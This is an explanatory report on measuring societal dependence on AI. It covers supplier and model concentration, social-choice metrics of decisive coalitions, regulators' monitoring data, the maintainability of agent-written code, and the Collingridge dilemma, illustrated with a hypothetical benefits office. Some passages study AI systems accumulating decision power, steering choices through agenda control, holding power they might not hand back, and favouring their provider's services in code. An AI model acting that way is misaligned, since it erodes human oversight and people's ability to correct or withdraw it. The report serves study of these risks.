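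If all three suppliers sell agents that run on the same underlying model, then that model has 100% of the market when shares are counted by model, and the index is 10,000. If only the largest and smallest suppliers share a model, the shares are 70% and 30%, and the index is 5,800.

The level to count depends on the failure one is worried about. A supplier that goes bankrupt or doubles its prices harms its own customers, so the shares of suppliers matter. If a model misreads a rule about disabled claimants' income, everyone whose agent runs on that model gets the same mistake, so the shares of models matter. For a power cut at a data centre, the shares of the companies that host the models matter.

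The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered chips the most concentrated layer. Many banks that never buy specialised chips still depend on chipmakers through their cloud providers.

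The Board also notes that open-weight models, whose weights are public, can reduce dependence on particular providers because a bank can run one on its own equipment. If three banks did this with the same model, a provider's outage would no longer affect all three, but their copies could still make the same mistakes.

### Functions that fail together

Market shares don't show how many tasks would stop at once. Suppose a ministry runs ten functions on ten separate systems, each of which is down one day in 100. If the failures are independent, two or more functions stop on the same day about 0.4% of the time. If the ministry moves all ten onto one equally reliable system, the average number of functions down on a given day is still 0.1, but all ten stop together one day in 100. A monitor who tracked average availability would see no change, although the ministry could no longer cover for a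 failed function by borrowing staff from the others.

To measure concentration, the ministry could list its functions, trace each to the systems it needs, and count how many functions would stop if each system failed. The highest count may belong to a system that people don't think of as an AI product, such as a shared login service. The ministry should also record which functions are urgent, because losing emergency payments for a day is worse than losing address changes.

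Outages sometimes reveal a shared dependence that nobody had listed. The Financial Stability Board cites a Singapore Management University working paper that found associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market.

A shared model can also cause trouble while it is working. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately, and it calls one possible result collective disempowerment. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets at most 250 claims a month wrong, and a colleague who reads it correctly may notice. If an agent misreads the rule, every copy would misread it the same way. The error could affect all 10,000 of the benefits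 office's monthly claims, and another ten million a month if the supplier's 1,000 other customers are offices of the same size.

### Who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure how concentrated decisions are. Its model uses social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions.

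The central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

Suppose three officials settle disputed benefits claims by majority vote. Any two of them can decide, so each pair is a minimal coalition. The government then gives an AI system two votes while each official keeps one, and a decision now needs three votes out of five. The AI can win with any one official, and the officials can win without it only if all three agree. Further votes for the AI would change the committee again:

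| Votes for the AI | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Can the officials win without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 3 | Any two officials | Yes, if two agree |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | The AI and any one official; all three officials | Yes, if all three agree |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | The AI and any one official | No |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | The AI alone | No |

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. When the AI has two votes, it belongs to seven of the eight decisive coalitions, and each official belongs to five. If the AI and the officials all voted by tossing a coin, the decision would match the AI's vote seven times in eight and each official's vote five times in eight. Before the AI joined, the decision would have matched each official's vote six times in eight.

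The size of the smallest coalition is less informative here because it was two before the AI arrived and is still two. The coalition used to consist of two officials and now consists of one official and the AI. Only this change in membership shows that the officials have lost influence.

The model has three pathways by which people lose influence. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. Suppose the AI has two votes and one official retires without a replacement. The AI gains no votes, but the remaining officials now have two votes out of four and need three, so they can't overrule it even when they agree. The benefits office lost its capable caseworkers in much the same way.

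Agenda control is harder to notice. The AI may have no vote, but it shapes which options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the three because people never learn about the options the AI left out. If the officials were choosing a new supplier from twelve bidders and an AI shortlisted three, any two officials could still settle the vote, but they couldn't choose one of the other nine unless they could reopen the list. A monitor who counted coalitions only for the shortlisted bidders would miss this. She could ask someone to read a few randomly chosen rejected bids and judge whether any belonged on the shortlist.

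### Votes and real influence

In the benefits office, the caseworker formally makes each decision, but if he approves every draft without scrutiny, the agent decides in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this problem, saying that formal authority could persist while effective influence disappears.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the AI has improved. The director could find out which by planting errors in the recommendations and seeing whether people catch them.

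The count also depends on which members are treated as separate. Suppose a committee of four people and five AI agents, each with one vote, needs five votes to make a decision. Any five members can decide if the agents run on different models and judge independently, but if all five agents run on one model and always agree, that model determines every outcome. The same problem arose with suppliers' market shares.

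A monitor should also record who can instruct or retrain the AI, because whoever controls it could gain influence. In the officials' committee, an AI that voted exactly as its supplier wished would in effect give the supplier two votes. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper worries more about people using AI to seize power than about gradual disempowerment. The commenter doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if developers can align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. That doubt applies less to lost skills, because people can lose skills even if no AI is misaligned.

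### Is the end state irreversible?

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The last row of the table would be an example if the AI had the same majority on every question. But three people who had to agree unanimously on everything would also form a single minimal coalition. Whether the condition is a sign of lost human agency therefore depends on who is in the coalition.

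Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would be in control and would have to decide to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated.

The first reason depends heavily on the words "for all choices". If an AI system has the final say on benefits claims but parliament can change the committee's voting rules, parliament can restore the officials' majority. The AI's consent would become necessary only if it also controlled the rules and whoever enforces them. Even then, an AI with no entrenching goal might hand power back when asked.

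The other two reasons are about time and cost, and neither follows from how the votes are arranged. In month 24, the benefits office would need seven months to retrain its staff, which is a serious problem but not a permanent one. A whole society that had lost its last experts would find it much harder to train new ones.

An organisation can also get into trouble long before it reaches the formal end state. In month 24, a shutdown would cause a backlog at the benefits office, but a count of formal powers would still put the office nowhere near that end state.

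Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities for this reason. The first is how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the probability that people will keep or recover meaningful influence rather than lose it permanently. A country could score low on the first and high on the second if people had little say now but could realistically regain it. Counting coalitions mainly helps with the first.

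For the second, Moon and Boudreaux's end state is less useful than their recommendation that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including the expertise and institutional knowledge it would need. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as critical infrastructure and military decisions.

### What financial regulators collect

Financial regulators already monitor how far banks and insurers depend on technology suppliers. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members about AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It then proposed indicators, some of which authorities were already collecting in some form:

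| Indicator | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers | Many authorities ask about outside suppliers |
| Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group | A few ask which services are critical, and mostly rely on firms' own ratings |
| Suppliers' market shares | Several assess concentration from the suppliers that firms use most |
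| Cost and time of switching between AI services | Little sign that anyone studies substitutes in depth |
| Number of institutions that use the same pre-trained model | Few collect data on whether AI makes firms act alike |

Fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Most reporting was voluntary, so the firms that responded may not have been typical. Definitions were also inconsistent. Some firms report a model they bought and modified as a supplier's, while others report it as their own, which could make dependence look lower than it is.

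The Board considers the surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority among the richest public sources. In 2024, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in UK financial services, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. Firms rated only about 16% of the uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly material to their business.

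Calculating a Herfindahl-Hirschman index from these percentages would require the individual shares. The top three model providers' combined 44% would contribute 646 to the index if their shares were 15%, 15% and 14%, but 1,608 if they were 40%, 2% and 2%. The 44% is also based on how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it.

The European Union has gone beyond surveys by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). On 18 November 2025, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used those registers to designate critical providers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

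The European Supervisory Authorities list 19 critical ICT third-party providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the authorities assessed how much the financial system relied on each provider, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated the risk was, and what range of services it supplied. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that each provider gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. This gives European regulators powers over suppliers that most of the survey-based monitoring does not provide.

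However, the Act covers information technology in general. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the list includes providers of cloud services, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology. A bank's register might show a contract with a cloud company but not which AI model the bank uses through it. The Financial Stability Board similarly found that risks from AI can be hard to identify in general reporting on suppliers.

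The Board's proposed indicators for concentration and ease of replacement don't measure whether staff could do the work without AI. RAND started work on a related gap in 2026. Boudreaux said in June that his team was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. If such audits become available, regulators could use them alongside their data on suppliers, but would still need withdrawal tests.

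### Adding more suppliers

Splitting work among several suppliers lowers a high concentration index, but it may not make an office any safer if the suppliers' agents share a model or a cloud provider. If the benefits office divides its claims equally among three suppliers, its index falls from 10,000 to 3,333 whether or not their agents share either one. The office may also be unable to find out whether they do. The Financial Stability Board considers these indirect dependencies one of the hardest areas to assess, because AI supply chains are complex and financial firms have limited means of monitoring AI companies.

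The director could test directly for shared failures by giving two of the agents the same 500 old claims and comparing their mistakes. If each agent gets 2% wrong, each makes ten mistakes. If those mistakes were independent, the two agents would fail on the same claim only 0.2 times on average, so usually not at all. Seven shared mistakes would be a strong warning that the agents fail together, whatever their suppliers say about the underlying models. Some overlap is likely even between unrelated models, because certain claims are hard for everyone. She could allow for that by checking whether experienced caseworkers get the same claims wrong.

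Suppliers whose systems really are independent give the office some protection. If one fails, the other two can keep working and may be able to take over its claims. Having several suppliers also gives the director more bargaining power, and she can use disagreements between their systems to find claims that need a closer look. The Pentagon moved from one model to several for similar reasons. But the Financial Stability Board points out that too many suppliers can make a firm's systems complex and difficult to manage.

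Adding suppliers would not restore the caseworkers' skills. If one of the three agents failed in month 24 and the others had no spare capacity, the office would have about 3,333 claims a month to decide by hand but enough capable staff for only 1,250. If a court suspended the use of AI in benefits decisions, all three agents would stop on the same day, even if they used different models.

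## Whether people can read and maintain what AI systems produce

A court order could stop all three agents in a day, but the office would still be using what they had written. Suppose that over two years they have produced the program that calculates payments, the letters to claimants and 300 pages of guidance for caseworkers. After the agents stop, parliament changes how savings count towards a claim, and somebody has to change the program. If only an AI system can do that, the office must pay people the wrong amounts, buy a new program or ask the court for an exemption.

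The backlog figures for a shutdown don't account for repairs to the payment program. Starting in month 24, the office could retrain 35 caseworkers in seven months and still have nobody who could repair the program. The program may also rely on services from the agent's own provider, since models tend to favour their provider's services when they write code.

### Legibility, maintainability and correctness

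Legibility is how easily a competent person can understand what an AI system has produced. Maintainability is how easily someone other than the author can correct or extend it. They often go together, but not always. The office's guidance might consist of 900 rules, each in one plain sentence. Anyone can read it, but if the income limit appears in 60 of the rules, an official who changes it must find all 60, and the guidance contradicts itself if she misses one. The payment program might instead keep the limit in a single labelled table, which a clerk could update in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

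An artifact can be easy to read and change but still be incorrect. For example, a clearly written program can use last year's income limit. Offices usually check correctness first, by running tests. A program could pass them all and pay everybody the right amount, even though nobody on the staff can read or change it.

Programmers have long described such problems as debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for releasing immature code to save time now, at the risk of slower work later. This technical debt is a property of the code, while more recent terms describe what people fail to understand about it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reviews several of these terms. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system. Others use it for a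 decline in people's own mental skills, which is closer to what a withdrawal test measures.

"Comprehension debt" overlaps with cognitive debt. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, modify and maintain it safely. Under this definition, the team knows it is putting off understanding the code, whereas cognitive debt can build up without anybody noticing. Even tidy code can carry a lot of cognitive debt if everyone who understood it has left.

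### When new developers take over

The benefits office needs to know whether a person who did not write the code can change it without AI. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

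The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the solution they received had been written with AI. Any benefit from the earlier use of AI was at most small and highly uncertain. AI had cut the median completion time in the first phase by 30.7%, and this saving did not visibly make the next developer's work harder.

This is fairly good evidence that AI assistance doesn't always make code hard for people to maintain. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A developer worked on every solution, and the assistant completed lines or answered questions. An agent can now write a whole feature that nobody reads. The experiment also covered only one handover, while cognitive debt may build up over hundreds of changes.

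*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 popular GitHub repositories over the same period, tracking later changes until the end of January 2026. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files, though the gap then narrowed.

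Fewer changes might mean that the agents' files worked well. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also have avoided files they found hard to understand, or that some files may not have been in use. The 83% is also hard to interpret as evidence of human ability, because the researchers identified agents by the account name on each change. If a developer had an AI write a fix and submitted it under her own name, the fix would count as human work.

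### Agents that build on agents' code

Two larger experiments replaced the human maintainer with another agent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real programming problems and deleted the bodies of the functions each problem involved. An agent rewrote the missing code. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests the original code had passed and did not already solve the problem. An agent then tried to solve the problem twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's.

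They did this with four models on four collections of problems. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer problems when it started from agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It solved more in three and the same number in one. On the problems that all four models could attempt, the average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Each model attempted each problem only once per condition, and one collection had just 16 shared problems, so some of the individual differences are probably due to chance.

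In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used longer sequences to find out where such losses come from. They reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third changes, building both on the developers' earlier work and on their own.

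Starting from their own work, agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks. When all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points. An agent's earlier code might be harder to build on, or it might already contain faults that nobody had repaired. Pan and colleagues separated these explanations by checking whether the agent's code passed the earlier tests before the new task began:

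| State of the agent's earlier code | Later tasks | All tests passed, starting from developers' code | All tests passed, starting from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The last row shows no disadvantage. Agents almost never repaired the faults they inherited, but when the agent code they started from was sound, they did as well as when they started from the developers' code.

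The 14 points probably overstate the harm to a team that checks its agents' work. The agents never saw the tests, and nobody sent failed work back to them. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, which a real customer would presumably notice.

Patel and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the last row, because the agent code in their experiment had also passed its tests and still caused losses. Task size may explain some of the difference. Patel and colleagues found the largest loss on problems that often involved several files, while the typical change in Pan and colleagues' benchmark affected one file and 17 lines. An awkward design may cause problems less often when changes are small. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

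One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows how code can pass its tests and still cause trouble later. Developers had updated a scheduling library for a new version of Python by defining some missing names once for a whole file. An agent given the same task changed only the lines the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. But code that developers added later relied on the shared definitions, so when the agent attempted a third task on top of its own version, eight of ten tests failed in code unrelated to the new request.

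Neither experiment provides much evidence about people. Patel and colleagues left out human maintainers because including them would have meant recruiting many developers. The results could understate the difficulty for people, because an agent can search 20,000 lines of repetitive code in minutes, while a person might give up. They could also overstate it, because an experienced programmer might notice the missing definitions at once.

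### How well people know code they generated

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers on code they had produced themselves. Participants wrote the code for one small Java task alone, used a chatbot for another, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, using a ready-made solution for the third, and asked participants to find the errors. Participants did not know beforehand that they would be given this test.

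| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, participants found errors 22% faster in code they had written alone than in code from the chatbot. The plausible range is about 1% to 38%, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The chatbot still saved time overall on these small tasks, cutting average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 while adding only half a minute to the search for errors. But participants also missed more errors, and ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who left any remaining trouble to deal with later.

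People who kept more of the chatbot's code, and who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error. Giving the AI more autonomy may widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues with 54 students, in which those who built a website with a coding agent understood their own code much less well than those who used a chatbot.

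Memory accounted for part of the advantage of writing one's own code. Participants said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. The test came soon after the programming, so this advantage might shrink within months. Two years later, many of the staff at the benefits office would be reading code they had never seen, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The experiment can't show whether unseen AI code is harder for them than unseen human code, because a language model wrote two of the three unseen programs.

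### Teams that hand maintenance back to AI

People who don't understand a program can also ask an AI to repair it. Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents, most of whom also use them in their own work. They then surveyed 80 other people who build such agents. One interviewee said his team had gone from producing a few hundred lines of changes a week to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up" reading them. At another organisation, AI was on course to produce 15 million lines a month, up from about four million a year.

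Interviewees also complained about the code itself. Agents added new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and sometimes left the old version of a feature beside the new one, so a reader had to understand both. Teams accepted the code because it worked and deadlines were close. One developer said he knew there was "a landmine" in it but had to keep moving.

When something broke, some developers asked an agent to fix it and then ran the tests. Only 53.9% of survey respondents considered this effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices they rated. Lyu and colleagues argue that it works around comprehension debt without reducing it, and increases dependence on AI. Each repair that nobody reads leaves people understanding less of the program, so they have more reason to ask the agent next time.

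These interviewees are not typical, because they build coding agents for a living and 15 of the 20 worked at large technology companies. Their accounts don't necessarily conflict with the 83% of changes that Sawada and colleagues attributed to people, since those changes were to older files in public projects and some may have been AI repairs recorded under a person's name. No one yet knows how often ordinary organisations hand maintenance back to AI.

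### Following an AI system's reasoning

Software is convenient to study because tests show whether a change worked, but guidance, policies and written reasoning have no such tests. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) propose a measure that might extend to these kinds of text. They give a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning, let the weaker model finish the problem, and record whether it gets the right answer. They repeat this with longer and longer portions and average the results.

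Suppose a weaker model solves 40% of a set of problems after seeing a quarter of the reasoning, 50% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% after all of it. The reasoning's score is the average, 62.5%. Reasoning that skips steps should score lower, because the weaker model can't fill them in.

A model could score very well by stating the answer in the first line of its reasoning, which would make the reasoning useful without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured whether the weaker model's successes are spread across the reasoning or bunched at one point.

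They applied both measures to about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. More accurate models tended to score somewhat lower on the first measure (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of the 12. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the more accurate models and ranked first. The first measure also helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts.

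The readers in this study were small language models, and people may have trouble with different parts of the reasoning. But the benefits office could use the same procedure with people. A caseworker could read the first half of the agent's reasoning on an old claim, with the decision removed, and then decide the claim herself. A colleague of similar experience would decide it without the reasoning. If the reasoning rarely helps, caseworkers probably can't use it to check the agent's work, however fluent it is.

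### What an indicator would record

For software, the most direct indicator is how long a person takes to make a specified change without AI. The director could ask a programmer who didn't write the payment program to add a new allowance to a copy of it. The clock should stop only when the new allowance works and all the old tests still pass, since Pan and colleagues' results looked much better without the second condition. She should set a time limit and record an unfinished change as a failure, because dropping failures from the average would make the program look easier to maintain as more people gave up.

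Suppose a programmer takes 5 hours to make the change in January and 9 hours to make a similar one in July. The payment program may have become harder to change, or she may be out of practice. To find out which, the director can also have her make a comparable change in both months to an older program that people wrote and nobody has altered since. If that takes 4 hours both times, the problem is probably the payment program. If it rises from 4 hours to 7, she has probably lost skill, which rewriting the payment program would not restore. The director may also have trouble finding volunteers, since METR found programmers increasingly reluctant to work without AI.

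A second indicator is the share of modules, the separate parts of a program, that somebody on the staff can explain. If the payment program has 40 modules and somebody can explain 30 of them, the share is 75%. If only one programmer can explain 18 of those 30 and she leaves, the share falls to 30%, although the code hasn't changed. The director should also record how many people can explain each module.

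She shouldn't rely only on asking the programmers how well they understand the code. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave the same rating to code they had written and code they had generated, though participants as a group did worse on the generated code. Ratings did predict performance to some extent, so they could help her decide which modules to test first. She could then plant errors for the programmer to find, or ask the programmer to predict what the module will pay in ten unusual cases before anyone runs it.

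Tools that score code quality automatically would be much cheaper. They count features that tend to make code hard to follow, such as long functions and duplicated passages. Borg and colleagues report that scores from one such tool, CodeHealth, are correlated with maintenance costs and with how slowly new developers settle in, although the lead researcher works for the company that makes it. In experiments with agents, however, Patel and colleagues found that most traditional measures of code quality did not explain why agents failed on other agents' code. Subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors.

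In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a much larger comparison of agents' and developers' solutions, drawing on a pool of 628,000 recorded issues. They will analyze the solutions automatically, so the study should show whether agents' code scores worse but not whether people can change it.

### The comparison with compilers

Hardly anyone reads machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Programmers write in a more readable language, which a program called a compiler translates into machine code. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees recalled that people distrusted compilers at first and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped writing machine code. "AI will be the same thing," he said. If he is right, there is no more point in timing people as they struggle with AI-written code than in timing them on machine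 code.

Programmers can ignore machine code because the source code records what the program should do, and they can recompile it if the machine code is lost. A request to an agent usually records much less. The typical instruction in Pan and colleagues' benchmark was 24 words long, and many different programs could satisfy an instruction that short. The agent decides the rest, such as what happens when a claimant leaves a field blank, and its choices may be recorded only in the code.

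Compilers are also more predictable. A programmer can keep a version she trusts and expect the same source to produce a program that behaves the same way. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees got different results from identical runs of an agent, and a provider's update could change an agent's behaviour even when the team had not changed its own code or instructions. An office that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid surprise updates, but it would still need to check each result.

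The interviewee who made the comparison also described how these gaps might close. A team would keep detailed specifications, tests and the means to rebuild the software, and have an AI rewrite the code from scratch whenever it needed a change. Lyu and colleagues call this "regenerative software", and 67.1% of survey respondents rated the idea effective. The idea was mostly a proposal, so the rating is weak evidence of how well it works.

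The office could test this on a copy of the payment program by deleting a module, having another supplier's model rewrite it from the specification, and comparing the old and new versions on 10,000 past claims. If the payments matched, the office could replace that module without anyone reading the code. Any mismatch would probably reveal a rule that the specification had left out. Such gaps are likely, because one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had to ask coworkers why code looked the way it did when nobody had written down the reason.

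A successful rebuild would lower the cost of switching suppliers, but it would still require an AI system. The question would then be whether staff could read and maintain the specification, and the director could use the same two indicators to check. She could time an unaided official as he changed the savings rule and its tests, and count the sections that someone on the staff could explain.

A successful rebuild might be all the office needs for a program that prints address labels. But a claimant who appeals her benefit payment will want to know why she received less this month. An official can answer from the specification only if the payment program followed it in her case, and 10,000 matching payments don't guarantee that it did if her circumstances are new.

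## Acting early or late: the Collingridge dilemma

Timing a programmer on the payment program and testing 40 caseworkers without the agent both take staff time, which the director will find hard to justify while the agent is working well. If claimants start winning appeals, she will have a strong reason to test everybody, but by then she may have too few capable people to act on the results.

David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described this bind in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars,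 but nobody could predict the air pollution. By 1980, everyone could see the pollution, but changing cars had become very difficult.

### The two premises

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates the dilemma as a formal argument. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow. Control is therefore impossible early and not feasible late. The argument needs a premise about knowledge (nobody can foresee the harm early) and a premise about control (correcting it late is not feasible), and either could be false even if the other is true.

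The premise about knowledge often fails because new technologies can do harm in familiar ways. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that much of the damage from a new product comes from the energy it uses, its exhaust or its waste. Scientists can often predict this damage before they understand the product itself. They know much less when nobody has discovered the mechanism of harm, or when the harm depends on how people adapt. Parson thinks Collingridge's problem is strongest in the second case.

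Dependence on AI is a case of people adapting, but it is partly predictable, because people know that unused skills fade. In month 0 the director could have predicted that some caseworkers would lose their skills, but not how fast or whether the loss would ever matter.

Parson's history is fairly encouraging about control. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they started cleaning them up, but they caught up. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma, whereas Parson counts it as a success. Its risks were hard to calculate, but a few competent operators ran the plants and built precaution into the equipment, procedures and training. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. Benefits offices have fewer of the nuclear operators' advantages, since there are many offices and nobody requires their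 staff to rehearse a failure of the agent.

He concludes that history refutes the strict reading of the dilemma, on which adequate control is impossible, but that the tension between knowledge and control is real. Croy reaches a similar view by denying that every technology is either a mystery or fully understood. People could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a car in 1908, though still imperfectly. If knowledge grows by degrees, there may be a period when people know enough to act and acting is still practical.

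Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. The benefits office can be more precise, because it can work out the month in which a shutdown becomes more disruptive than the office can tolerate.

### Decisions that are cheap to reverse

Collingridge did not regard his dilemma as hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses in applying it to AI. He doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he looked for ways to keep control cheap. His main advice was to prefer corrigible decisions. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it is also quick and cheap. (AI researchers use the same word for a system that accepts correction. Collingridge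 applied it to decisions.)

Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected much of the rest of Collingridge's advice. He wanted people to keep several technical options open and to choose technologies that still perform tolerably when a decision about them proves wrong. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they are abandoned. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

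He also warned of a "hedging circle". Energy planners who fear a shortage assume that demand will grow, so they build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand does grow and the forecast appears to have been right. The benefits office could enter a similar circle. The director expects the agent to go on drafting every decision, so she leaves vacancies unfilled. Parliament passes more complicated rules because an agent can apply them. A year later, the office can't manage without the agent, as her plan had assumed.

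A more corrigible plan would give the agent half the claims and keep 20 caseworkers deciding the other 5,000 by hand. Switching the agent off would then never cause a bigger backlog than the 12,500 claims of month 12, however long the office had used it. But the office would have to pay for 20 people to do work that the agent could have done.

Croy mainly criticises Collingridge for giving no way to decide whether such a cost is worth paying. Suppose keeping caseworkers' skills up costs £10,000 a month, or £240,000 over two years, and would save £2 million if the office had to stop the agent suddenly. This spending pays for itself only if the chance of a sudden stop in those two years is above 12%. Somebody has to estimate that chance, but Collingridge had denied that anyone could make such predictions early on.

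This is a good objection to a rule that every technology must be corrigible. Liebert and Schmidt add that people who applied his criteria strictly might stop developing new technologies. Croy's proposal is more modest. When people know little, they should pursue several options and make sure that some of them are corrigible. A government with 1,000 benefits offices could let most of them use the agent freely and have 50 keep deciding claims by hand. Staff in those 50 offices could also train the others.

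### When the warning is also the damage

When a city's monitors record twice as much smog as before, the extra smog doesn't weaken the government's power to regulate car exhaust, although carmakers may have grown richer and better at resisting regulation. In the benefits office, monitoring counts the caseworkers who can work unaided, and those same caseworkers would have to take over from the AI system. A lower count is stronger evidence that the director should act, but it also means that acting will be harder.

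Suppose the office can bear a backlog of at most 18,750 claims. The table shows how the evidence and the cost grow together:

| Month | Caseworkers who can decide claims unaided | Share of the 40 who can't | Backlog from switching the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 25% | 3,750 |
| 12 | 20 | 50% | 12,500 |
| 16 | 15 | 63% | 18,750 |
| 18 | 12 or 13 | 69% | about 22,500 |

The office reaches its limit in month 16. Suppose an update makes the agent miscount pension income, and the first successful appeals reveal this in month 18. A monitor who waits for visible harm is two months late. A withdrawal test in month 12 would have shown that half the caseworkers couldn't do the work without it, while a shutdown was still feasible.

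The month 12 test leaves the director four months to act. She has to report the result, persuade her superiors and find the money, which could easily take that long. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in machines such as robots, separates the delay before effects become visible from the delay before institutions respond. If the office needs five months to make a decision, a test in month 12 is also too late. She should therefore find out how long a decision usually takes and run the test more than that long before month 16.

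She could also leave the agent running in month 12 while she trains five caseworkers a month and gives everyone enough practice to prevent further losses. All 40 would be capable by month 16. When the fault came to light in month 18, she could stop the agent that day with no backlog.

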